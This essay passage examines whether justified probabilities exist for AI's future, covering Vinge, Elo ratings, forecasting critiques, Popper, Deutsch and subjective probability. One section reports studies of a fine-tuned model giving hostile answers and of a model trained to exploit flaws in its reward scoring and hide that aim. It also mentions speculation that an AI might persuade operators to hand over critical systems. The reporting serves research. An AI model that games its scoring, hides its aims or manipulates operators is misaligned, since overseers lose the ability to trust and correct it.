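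The first step is the most likely to fail. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could coherently have the sole purpose of turning the universe's matter into park benches, but he set this possibility aside because he couldn't see why anyone would choose to build one. He allowed that a superintelligence might acquire unintended values by accident, but said this would take a serious mistake. The track hypothesis is therefore only as reliable as the builders' control over the superintelligence.

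### What Vinge conceded

Some participants objected less to the claim that the future was unknowable than to its effect on discussion. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on future technology, complained that many conversations ended with the remark that nobody can predict anything about the world after the Singularity. He said this stopped all further inquiry, just as "It is the Will of God" does among religious believers. Hanson quoted him and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who told others off for trying to predict that world. Sandberg's complaint is a fair description of lazy argument and a reason to ask for evidence before accepting the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

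Vinge replied that speculating about superhuman minds was fun and, if the transition was slow, "a matter of life and death". Hanson's main point was that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way. Vinge wrote that he had no "killer argument" to offer on this point, but his intuition still favoured the strong version of unknowability. He apologized that some of his reasons depended on assumptions about what superhumanity would be like, particularly on analogies with distributed computer systems.

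Vinge also said that over the previous five or ten years he had come to find a more level-headed view increasingly plausible. People are conscious of only a small part of their own thinking, and a superhuman being might be similar. The part that made final decisions might be no deeper than a human, while the rest of the system gathered and compared vast amounts of information outside that part's awareness. To the being itself, this might feel like having extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge called this picture "fairly imaginable", which contrasts with the idea of an opaque wall.

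Vinge defended without reservation only the milder claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". Hanson found little to object to in Vinge's wording, and he granted that future technology might allow styles of thinking radically different from human ones. He challenged the timing instead. He said most thoughtful people would agree that their descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

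Nine days later, after Vinge had restated his position, Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle". He had decided that Vinge seemed to mean little more by "singularity" than that big changes would come with superhuman minds. That is a little unfair, because if the future will be less understandable than the past, forecasters have reason to spread their probabilities more widely than history alone would suggest, though not to stop assigning them.

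In the same reply, Vinge recalled once suggesting, possibly through a character in a story, that after the Singularity any goal that humans could state and objectively measure might be attainable, which is a prediction about results but not methods. He agreed that the physicist Michael Nielsen had found exceptions.

### Predicting the win without the moves

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, explained how such a prediction can work. He imagined Kasparov playing Mr. G, an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. To predict either player's move in a given position, he could only choose the best move he could find himself, so his prediction would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better still has content, because he puts more probability on final positions that are wins for Kasparov than on draws or wins for Mr. G.

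His everyday example is a ride to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't say whether the friend driving will turn left or right at the next junction, but is confident that they will reach the airport. Scientists usually predict by working forward from the present state, as astronomers do with the planets. The passenger can predict the arrival without knowing where the car started, but does need to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough to do so and knows the city.

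Yudkowsky and others came to use the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being unsure what a smarter agent will do but confident about what it will achieve.

Uncertainty about a smarter mind's actions differs from plain ignorance, as Yudkowsky showed with another thought experiment. He would write down, for every chess position, how likely he thought Kasparov was to make each legal move. A computer would then play by picking moves at random with those probabilities. Yudkowsky's forecast of the next move would be the same against either opponent, but he would expect to beat the computer easily and lose badly to Kasparov. He would welcome an unlikely move from the computer as a probable blunder, but the same move from Kasparov would worry him because Kasparov had probably seen something he had missed.

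One reader objected, in a comment on *Belief in Intelligence*, that none of this is remarkable. Anyone can predict the temperature of a room with a thermostat set to 20°C without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather and on how many people are inside. The thermostat switches the heating on or off to close the gap between the actual temperature and the setting. The comparison makes the idea less mysterious and shows its limits. The forecast fails if the boiler is too weak for a very cold night or if somebody has changed the setting.

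### A 400-point advantage

Chess ratings put numbers on the argument. The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, rates players according to their past results. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. If A is rated 400 points above B, the exponent is −1, so E is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over a hundred games A should collect about 91 points, for example from 91 wins and 9 losses, or from 82 wins and 18 draws. The expected score is 0.99 with an 800-point advantage and 0.5 when the ratings are equal.

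This calculation requires only the two ratings, so a person who knows nothing about chess strategy can make the forecast, even though they couldn't play as well as A. This answers the strong form of the outguessing argument. Someone would have to be as smart as a superhuman mind to reliably predict its choices, but not to predict how well those choices will turn out.

Even the moves can be partly predicted. Regan's *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine* estimates the probability of a move from the player's Elo rating and how a computer values that move compared with the alternatives. A strong player will probably find a move that is clearly best, but the choice is much harder to predict when several moves are nearly equal. However, the model needs a computer that can evaluate the moves well, and nobody has an equivalent way to evaluate the decisions of a mind smarter than every existing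 human and machine.

The Elo forecast similarly depends on ratings, which come from earlier games between players who were all trying to win under the same rules. The first superintelligence to act in the world would have no such record. It also wouldn't be limited to the legal moves of a board game, and it might find actions that nobody had considered. People could still judge that it was probably more capable than they were, but to turn that judgment into a figure like 0.91, they would need evidence that a new kind of agent couldn't yet have provided.

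### When nobody knows the goal

All these examples also depend on knowing what the agent wants. Suppose A is still 400 points stronger than B, but an observer thinks there is an even chance that somebody has bribed A to lose. If A is honest, the expected score is 0.91. If A has taken the bribe, it is about 0, because A can simply resign. The observer's overall expectation is

0.5 × 0.91 + 0.5 × 0 ≈ 0.45.

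The forecast is now slightly worse for A than for a player no better than B. Even an 800-point advantage would raise A's expected score only to about 0.5. Finding out whether A took the bribe would move it up or down by roughly 0.5. Once an agent is highly capable, the forecast depends far more on what the agent wants than on its exact level of ability.

Vingean uncertainty thus removes only part of the difficulty in Vinge's 1993 essay. People can foresee where a superhuman mind's ideas will lead without thinking of those ideas themselves, but they must know its aim. Clemmensen raised this problem of knowing the aim in July 1998, after Hanson offered one of his own papers as an example of mathematical predictions about behaviour after the Singularity. Clemmensen called the paper well reasoned but objected that its assumptions about a superintelligence's structure and motives, though reasonable,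 were unsupported.

Bostrom's prediction about space stands up to this objection better than his track hypothesis does. An agent that wants as much pleasure as possible can use more matter and energy, and so can one that wants as many park benches as possible. A forecaster can therefore expect either to expand without knowing which will exist. The prediction fails for agents with limited aims, such as Clemmensen's superintelligences that destroy themselves or stay hidden. The probability of expansion depends on how likely the agent is to have a goal that more resources would serve. This likelihood is easier to judge than the exact goal, though judging it still requires some opinion about goals.

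The prediction also has one weak test. Vinge had suggested that we see no sign of other civilizations because they are too weird to interact with. Bostrom disagreed because he expected superintelligences to spread visibly. If he is right, the lack of visible signs suggests that no superintelligence has arisen close enough and early enough for its expansion to reach us. But if superintelligences are common in the universe, he is probably wrong.

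Knowing agents' goals and abilities is less useful for predicting the outcome when several of them compete. Two players of equal strength each have an expected score of 0.5, so knowing that both badly want to win doesn't help predict which one will. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent competitors, and the track hypothesis is much simpler if he was right. With many competitors, the world might end up as a compromise that matches nobody's values, or as something they all wanted to avoid. In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge described two states racing to build a military superintelligence, each sure that the first to succeed will win for good. The race comes down to a few final hours in which both take enormous risks. Vinge thought this could be "a real extinction event", which would be neither side's goal even though both sides would be capable and have known goals.

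Competition can make other things easier to predict. One can predict that two bakeries on the same street will charge similar prices for similar bread without knowing what either baker wants. Similarly, if some of a large number of superhuman agents expand into space and the rest stay at home, those that expand will end up holding most of the territory, even if they start as a small minority. This forecast relies on selection among agents, so it can hold even when little is known about what any one of them wants. But it gives little indication of what the winners would do with the territory, which is what people would most like to know.

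### What developers know about their models' goals

When Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless somebody made a serious mistake, he could only guess how people would build one. Developers of today's language models adjust a very large network by training it on examples and rewarding the behaviour they want, rather than writing a goal into a program. They then test what it does. Experiments can test whether developers can predict what a given round of training will produce.

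A developer who looks only at the task a model is being taught may fail to predict how its behavior will change. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security holes and did not mention them. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, sometimes declaring that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the effect disappeared, although the code was equally insecure.

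This result raises another problem for Vingean forecasting. Kasparov wants to win every game, and at every junction the driver wants to reach the airport, but the retrained GPT-4o gave hostile answers to some questions and ordinary answers to most. If a system has no single aim across situations, we can't predict where it will end up just from knowing that it is very capable.

Examining a trained model can reveal some of what its training left unclear. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in its training, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without being told the aim. Three found it, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the network's internal workings. The fourth team, which could question the model but had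 no access to its internals or training data, did not find it.

So a developer with full access can sometimes learn what a model is aiming for, while an outside forecaster who can only talk to it may not. But the teams were examining a model less capable than they were, with an aim that other people had planted. A superhuman model might be better at hiding its aim, and nobody would know the correct answer to check the audit against.

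## The case that no justified probabilities exist for AI's future

Most people who reject probabilities for AI's future doubt that anyone has the evidence or the theory to support them. They don't rely on a Singularity, and would object to Hubinger's figure even if no machine ever became smarter than a person. Narayanan and Kapoor argue this in detail, though only against using extinction estimates in public policy. They don't object in principle to giving a unique event a probability. They call their argument empirical and allow that the situation could change, though they don't expect it to.

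Narayanan and Kapoor start from the political principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A company may bet on a hunch, but an official who wants to stop developers from releasing their models openly has to explain to them why the danger justifies the restriction. A forecast used to justify the restriction therefore needs reasons that a sceptic could accept. They think a forecaster can offer such reasons only by induction from past cases, by deduction from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust a personal judgment.

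### Induction, deduction and judgment

Induction works well for car insurance. Insurers have data on many past accidents, and choosing a different set of drivers for comparison might change the estimated risk by 20%, which is tolerable for them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that no reference class is ever uniquely correct, so AI differs from car accidents only in degree. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, has defended reference classes even for events that look unique. No country had left the euro by 2015, but he pointed out that a Greek exit could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is far less like anything in the past than a Greek exit was.

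The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, doubts that extrapolating from smaller AI disasters would get around this problem. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a good trend, and any trend would describe current systems, not the future ones that people worry about.

With a good enough theory, people can deduce a probability without past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do this because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon, and that everything else about his behaviour is predictable. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of attempts to estimate how much computing a human-level machine would need. These are based on the assumption that it would need about as many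 computations as a human brain, and on further assumptions about how many that is. Even if the assumptions were right, the estimates would help predict when people could build such a machine, but not whether they would lose control of it.

These objections are strong against a precise probability for the year 2100 but weaker against rough limits on probabilities over short periods. Nobody has a reference class for human extinction by tomorrow morning, but anyone who knows what today's machines can physically do can reasonably give it a tiny probability. The limits become looser over longer periods, and nothing in the theory determines when they become useless.

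That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a judgment must still rest on some induction or deduction, and that calling it subjective merely excuses the forecaster from explaining it. In the reasons participants gave in the 2022 extinction tournament, they found speculation instead of quantitative models. Participants speculated that an AI might talk operators into handing over critical systems, that it might cool the planet to make computers run faster and accidentally kill everyone, or that it might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone.

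Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who dispute whether human-level AI will transform society disagree less about the technology than about history, including how far ahead anyone can predict and whether progress keeps accelerating. They note that Hinton attributes the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and describes himself as "mildly depressed". If they are right, new technical results may do little to bring the estimates together. That supports the claim that the evidence doesn't require any single probability, though it doesn't make every probability equally good, since people can be wrong about history too.

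### What a track record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record isn't a reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk if the forecaster can't explain it. Being good at predicting elections doesn't show that someone can predict an alien landing. Long-range forecasts take decades to settle, and nobody would be left to score a correct forecast of extinction. They also argue that nobody can tell from a track record whether a forecaster exaggerates very small risks.

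Narayanan and Kapoor use two standard ways of scoring forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. They imagine a forecaster F who always states the true probability, and a forecaster G who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G is wrong on only about one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. They calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F scores better with the logarithmic score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

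These huge numbers come largely from the set-up. F and G forecast different events, most of which aren't rare, so luck on the ordinary events outweighs the small difference between the forecasters. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, one or two thousand questions would be enough with either score. Gross exaggeration would take even fewer to detect. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events should expect at least one to happen, because the chance that none does is 0.99^300, or about 5%. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will happen, and a sceptic will have good evidence that 1% was too high.

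The main obstacle is therefore the reference-class problem again, not the scoring of rare events. It is hard to find 300 settled questions that resemble extinction from AI closely enough for the results to carry over.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score could also push estimates up, since it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens. They think a forecaster considering a wide range of estimates will therefore report one near the top of that range.

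Narayanan and Kapoor say in a note that, strictly speaking, the score rewards reporting the average of the range, so someone torn evenly between 0.01% and 10% should report about 5%. The average is the right figure for comparing the expected losses from different policies, even though it looks inflated next to 0.01%. The suspicion about who becomes a forecaster is harder to dismiss, but also hard to test. There could be biases in the other direction, too. Narayanan and Kapoor find these less persuasive and set them aside because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That is a reasonable position about government, but it doesn't help determine how large the risk is.

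They also make their own claim about the risk, writing that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk", meaning the risk of extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A reader commenting on the essay asked how they could know this if the forecasts are so unreliable. They could answer that people can often tell whether something raises or lowers a risk without knowing how large the risk is. An engineer may know that a heavier lorry puts more strain on a bridge without knowing how likely the bridge is to collapse. But AI policy has no equivalent of the engineer's theory of loads, so their claim about restrictions needs its own argument, which they promised for a later essay.

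### The forecasters' replies

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode released days after the essay, attributed the argument to "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology", the theory that rational belief comes in degrees that follow the rules of probability. This criticism fits their argument poorly, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events and deny only that these particular probabilities are well supported.

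Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, gave a more practical reply in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, pointing out that people who refuse to give numbers still make claims about the future, in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, want policies that would help even if the risk is "negligible", a word readers will understand in very different ways. However, they argue that policymakers don't know what to do with numerical estimates of risk. As evidence, they cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

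Hickman also argued that probabilities let people see how they would change their minds. She imagined two people, one of whom puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and the other at 10%. The first sees a 1% chance that AI will enable a cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and the second sees an 80% chance. If the attack happened, the first would raise their estimate of the catastrophe risk to one in a thousand, but the second would raise theirs only to 10.2%, because they already thought the attack was likely.

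The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it happens, imply a risk of at least one in a hundred thousand, which is ten times the person's original figure. The mistake supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught it if the person had said that the risk was negligible but an attack would be worrying. But checking for consistency doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about truth, because it can't show which of two consistent sets of beliefs is more accurate.

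She also described how the Metaculus forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, while commentators still disagreed. Russia invaded on 24 February. The forecast summarized scattered evidence in a way headlines could not. But one event can't show whether forecasts of 70% come true 70% of the time, and forecasters had many earlier invasions to draw on.

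Both sides accept some forecasts about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor welcome forecasts of AI's test results and economic effects, because forecasters can build up a relevant record on these. They even accepted a Metaculus estimate of 96% that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, as Metaculus defined it, based on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. But they thought this definition was too weak for the forecast to matter much to policy. Their position therefore doesn't support the view that nothing in AI's future has a justified probability.

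### Small worlds and large worlds

Some economists and decision theorists argue more generally that Bayesian decision theory suits only some situations. In this theory, a person gives every possible outcome a probability, revises the probabilities as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the best expected result. In *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the physicist David Deutsch, Walker described the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between small worlds, where people can think through the possibilities before they act, and large worlds, where they have to deal with problems as they arise. Walker, following the economist Ken Binmore's reading, said that Savage, one of the theory's founders, thought it sensible only in small worlds. Walker gave high finance and the whole economy as examples of large worlds.

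The economists John Kay and Mervyn King base their book *Radical Uncertainty* (2020) on a similar contrast. They call uncertainty resolvable if people can remove it by looking something up or describe it with a known probability distribution, as with a roulette wheel. They call it radical if people can do neither, often because they can't describe the possibilities well enough to give them odds. In one of their examples, President Obama's advisers gave him widely different probabilities that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Obama said the chance was fifty-fifty, which Kay and King interpret to mean that he didn't know and had to decide anyway.

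This looks much like the argument over extinction from AI, in which experts offer a spread of numbers that hides how little they know. Yet Obama would hardly have sent the helicopters if he had thought the chance was one in a thousand. He didn't need a precise probability, but his decision makes sense only if he thought the chance was fairly high. Kay and King's case supports the claims that there are no frequencies for calculating AI's future and that nobody can list the possible outcomes, but it is weaker support for ignoring rough probabilities.

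### Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge

Calling the future a large world doesn't explain why nobody can complete the list of outcomes. The philosopher of science Karl Popper offered an explanation in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). His target was historicism, his name for theories, such as Marxism, that claim to predict the course of history from scientific laws. In the preface, as naimisha_forest quotes it in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he set out a refutation in five steps:

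1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore misconceived.

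Popper supported the second step by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". Someone who could say in 1957 exactly how the internet would work would already have invented it. He admitted that this argument wasn't a proof, but claimed to have proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. If he was right, even a superhuman machine could not foresee its own discoveries, so his limit, unlike Vinge's, doesn't depend on a gap between two levels of intelligence.

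The argument seems to apply directly to AI. Whether advanced AI turns out well depends partly on what researchers will learn about building and controlling it, which they can't know now.

One reply is that Popper proved less than he thought. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* points out that he used "future knowledge" to mean things people will know later but don't know now. By that definition nobody has such knowledge today, but this doesn't show that there will be any, or that nobody can predict what people will come to accept. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because they can't know the answers they don't know. The objection is logically correct but makes little practical difference, since nearly everyone expects future discoveries that nobody has thought of yet.

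A better reply separates predicting the content of a discovery from predicting that somebody will make it. In the early twentieth century some people predicted television without knowing how to build it. A software company can expect users to find bugs next year without knowing which ones, since it would already have fixed any it knew about. Popper's second step is about content, so he can't conclude from it that the timing, number or price effects of discoveries are unpredictable.

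Popper wrote that his refutation was compatible with testing economic theories by predicting that certain developments will happen under certain conditions. He said it ruled out historical prediction only to the extent that new knowledge influences events. New knowledge may have a large influence on AI's future, but a strong influence on an event doesn't by itself prevent people from estimating how often it happens.

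### Deutsch and the probability of new ideas

David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, follows Popper in rejecting predictions, but he rejects probabilities too. In *The Unknowable Future*, Zender quotes him as writing that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" when the outcome depends on new knowledge. A listener's summary of one of his talks, *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*, also reports him as calling the use of probability in such cases invalid.

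In the interview, Deutsch used energy forecasting to illustrate the problem. Someone forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because scientists had only recently discovered radioactivity and didn't know they could use it to produce energy. Even a forecaster who had somehow been told about nuclear power might have wrongly concluded that people would burn much less fossil fuel and that carbon dioxide would not build up. The forecaster would not have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power.

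Deutsch calls a forecast a prediction if it follows from a good explanation, and a prophecy if the forecaster claims to know what nobody can know yet. He considers an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. He accepts a probability that an asteroid from the asteroid belt will hit Earth, because it comes from a good explanation, but not one for objects from more distant regions, because he thinks it can't be estimated. He also rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of one in six for an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, though he thinks Ord's book contains many good arguments that don't depend on it.

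Deutsch applied this objection to Bostrom's comparison of inventions to balls drawn from an urn. White balls are beneficial and a black one destroys civilization, and Bostrom argued that if people keep drawing, they will eventually draw a black one. Deutsch replied that every white ball reduces the number of black ones, because new knowledge helps people defend themselves against dangers they haven't met yet. If each draw changes what is left in the urn, nobody can calculate the odds by assuming its contents stay fixed.

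That is a good objection to an urn with fixed contents, but statisticians routinely calculate probabilities for urns whose contents change, provided they know how each draw changes them. Deutsch would have to say that nobody knows how discoveries change the urn, and he doesn't quite say that. His claim that white balls remove black ones partly describes how they do, and he uses it to argue that people should draw faster.

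Even Deutsch has trouble keeping prediction and prophecy apart. Walker asked him about a passage in one of his books that seemed to say people would achieve immortality within a few lifetimes. Deutsch answered that if he had said the problem would be solved within some number of years, that was prophecy and he had been wrong to write it. Yet he praised *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?*, a book that gave reasons why the Soviet system could not last and, by his count, missed the date of its collapse by only five years. The Soviet Union's future surely depended on ideas that nobody had yet had. If a good explanation could still support an approximate date, a good explanation of how AI systems behave might support some forecasts about them.

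### The rate of discovery without its content

Popper's critics can say that rates of discovery are predictable in principle. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested whether these rates are predictable in practice, using the cost of technologies to measure progress. They noted that forecasting innovation might seem a contradiction in terms, since people usually think of innovations as unanticipated.

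They assumed that the cost of a technology follows a random walk with drift. If *y*(*t*) is the logarithm of the cost in year *t*, then

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*).

Here μ is the average yearly change, or drift, which is negative if the technology is getting cheaper, and *n*(*t*) is a random shock. The model contains no information about what engineers discovered. To forecast τ years ahead, one estimates μ from the last *m* yearly changes and extends the line. Because each shock permanently moves the starting point for the next year, errors accumulate. In the simplest version of the model, the average squared error grows in proportion to

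τ + τ²/*m*.

The first term comes from the shocks and the second from error in the estimated drift, whose effect grows with each year of the forecast. With *m* = 5, the expression is 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the expression, so it is about nine times as large for the twenty-year forecast.

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer, and kept the 53 whose improvement was statistically significant. They then made hindcasts, which are forecasts from a past date using only the data up to that date. With *m* = 5, they made 6,391 hindcasts up to twenty years ahead and compared the errors with those the model predicted.

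The forecast errors grew with distance much as the formula implies, but the simplest version predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond corrected this by allowing shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated. Some of the agreement is built in because they chose the strength of the correlation to fit the errors, but a single value worked well across nearly all twenty distances. At the longest distances, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

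For solar panels, Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in cost, which fell by about 10% a year. From a price of $0.82 per watt in 2013, their model gives a middle forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, with a wide spread around it, and a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. That outcome depends on discoveries nobody had yet made, and Deutsch says nobody can have a probability for such an outcome. He could answer that relying on a trend without an explanation is only induction, and that nothing guarantees the trend will continue. Farmer and Lafond claim only to know roughly how often, and by how much, such trends have failed.

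The test supports forecasters less than it seems to. Farmer and Lafond used the whole record to decide which technologies had improved, and forecasters at the time couldn't have seen that record. They left out 13 technologies, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Costs are also easier to forecast than most things people want to know about AI, because a price reflects many small improvements whose surprises partly cancel out. Whether people keep control of a powerful AI might depend on one discovery, and knowing that the average rate of progress is steady is little help in predicting whether a particular discovery will come in time.

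The test also doesn't cover a change in who does the research, because people did the research behind all these technologies. The records do include breaks in which a trend sped up or slowed down, and Farmer and Lafond count the resulting errors without modelling the breaks. The historian Henry Adams showed what can go wrong when someone extends a trend far beyond the data it came from. According to Fisher and Severini, he started in 1904 from the rate at which coal output doubled, later applied the same law to thought, and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

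If machines took over the research and costs began to fall several times faster, the drift estimated from past prices would be wrong, and past forecast errors would no longer show how wrong. A forecaster using *m* = 5 would need five years of new prices before the estimate fully reflected the change, which is far too slow if the change takes days or months, as Vinge had in mind.

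## The case that a probability can always be given

On the subjective view, every probability is a credence, or degree of belief, so a forecaster who can no longer rely on a price trend has lost evidence but can still give a probability. She can have a credence about anything she understands well enough to have an opinion on, including the effects of discoveries nobody has made. The astrophysicist Jaffe writes in *Knightian Uncertainty* that probabilities are "in our heads" and not out in nature. If he is right, it makes no sense to look for a probability in AI's future and report finding none.

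### Measuring a belief with an urn

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, worked out this view in 1926, partly in reply to Keynes. Keynes had described probabilities as logical relations between evidence and conclusions, which people can sometimes perceive. Ramsey said he couldn't perceive them and doubted anyone else could. He proposed measuring a belief by how far a person would act on it, for example by the odds at which she would bet. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti reached a similar view independently and wrote that probability does not exist, meaning that it does not exist outside people's minds.

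In 1954 Savage combined this idea with a theory of choice. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) describes how he gave a single set of axioms for both subjective probability and expected utility. An action's expected utility is the average value of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if she had a single probability for each event and always took the action with the highest expected utility. His theory does not treat Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty as a separate category.

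An interviewer can use an urn to turn a person's vague opinion into a number. Suppose the question is whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human and at no greater cost, will exist by the end of 2036. The interviewer offers the person a choice between two tickets. One wins if AGI exists by then, and the other wins if somebody draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, *n* of which are red. A winning ticket pays £100 on 1 January 2037.

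When *n* is 0, the urn ticket is worthless, and anyone who thinks AGI is possible by 2036 will take the other one. When *n* is 100, the urn ticket is certain to win. The interviewer adds red balls one at a time until the person no longer cares which ticket she gets. If that happens at 12 red balls, her credence in AGI by 2036 is 0.12. She never has to name a probability, and her dislike of risk doesn't distort the answer because both tickets offer the same prize. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve used a similar method in the laboratory. They found the chance of drawing a red ball at which their subjects were indifferent between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds.

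The method assumes that £100 is worth the same to the person whether or not the event happens. AGI might make everyone so rich that £100 hardly matters, and she would prefer the urn even if she thought AGI fairly likely. The method fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to collect the prize. A loan avoids this problem. A doubter pays a believer £100 now, and the believer pays back a larger sum in 2036 if humanity still exists. Ignoring interest, a believer with a credence of 10% breaks even by repaying about £111.

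A more basic difficulty is that the person may clearly prefer the AGI ticket with 3 red balls and the urn with 30, but have no idea which she prefers in between. If the interviewer insists on an answer, it may reflect the insistence more than any belief she already had. Savage's axioms exclude this case, since they require that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, Bewley (2002) dropped this requirement and built a theory in which people keep to the status quo unless they prefer an alternative to it. Savage's theorem therefore doesn't show that everybody has a probability for everything, since it gets that result partly by assuming that every comparison has an answer.

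The Reserve Bank of Australia paper *Monetary Policy-Making in the Presence of Knightian Uncertainty* (2000) cites Savage's axioms as the justification for maximizing expected utility, but only when there is a single probability distribution over future events.

### A Dutch book

Ramsey and de Finetti also argued that a person's credences have to be consistent with each other. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that AGI will exist by the end of 2036 and 0.5 that it won't, so she considers £60 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if AGI arrives by then, and £50 a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for £110. Exactly one ticket will pay, so she gets £100 back and loses £10 whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. If her credences were 0.3 and 0.5 instead, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from her for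 £80 and collect £100. She can avoid a Dutch book only if her two credences add up to 1.

The same trick works on less obvious mistakes. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to an AI system causing a day-long national blackout by 2030, but only 5% to such a blackout from any cause. The bookmaker sells her the AI ticket for £10 and buys the general ticket from her for £5, which leaves her £5 down. If an AI causes a blackout, the two payments of £100 cancel. If only something else causes one, she owes another £100, so she loses at least £5 whatever happens. A bookmaker can make a book like this against anyone whose credences break the rules of probability, but not against someone whose credences obey them.

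But consistent credences can still be badly wrong, as with Hickman's two forecasters. A person who is 99% sure that AGI will arrive next Tuesday, and 1% sure that it won't, is safe from a Dutch book. Showing that her credences are well founded would require evidence, which may never come. According to *A Bayesian model of Knightian uncertainty*, a main feature of uncertain beliefs is that nobody can objectively test whether they are right.

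The argument also assumes that the person will buy or sell at the same price, which second-hand dealers don't do. Someone who would pay at most £5 for the AGI ticket, and would sell it for no less than £20, can avoid every Dutch book without settling on a single probability.

### Why Soares thinks people must choose anyway

Nate Soares, who later ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defended the subjective view in a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. In *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares (2014) answered an acquaintance he called Sir Percy, who had said he couldn't give a probability to the idea that people are living in a computer simulation because his uncertainty about it was Knightian. Soares replied that Sir Percy would eventually have to act, and that acting involves weighing the odds. As Soares put it elsewhere in the series, under Bayesianism every choice is a bet about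 which available action is best, and refusing to choose is also an action with its own results.

Soares thought the term "Knightian uncertainty" lumped together different kinds of limited knowledge, such as when people can't turn a vague feeling into a precise number and when they expect that something they haven't imagined will happen. He didn't think either problem prevents a person from giving a credence.

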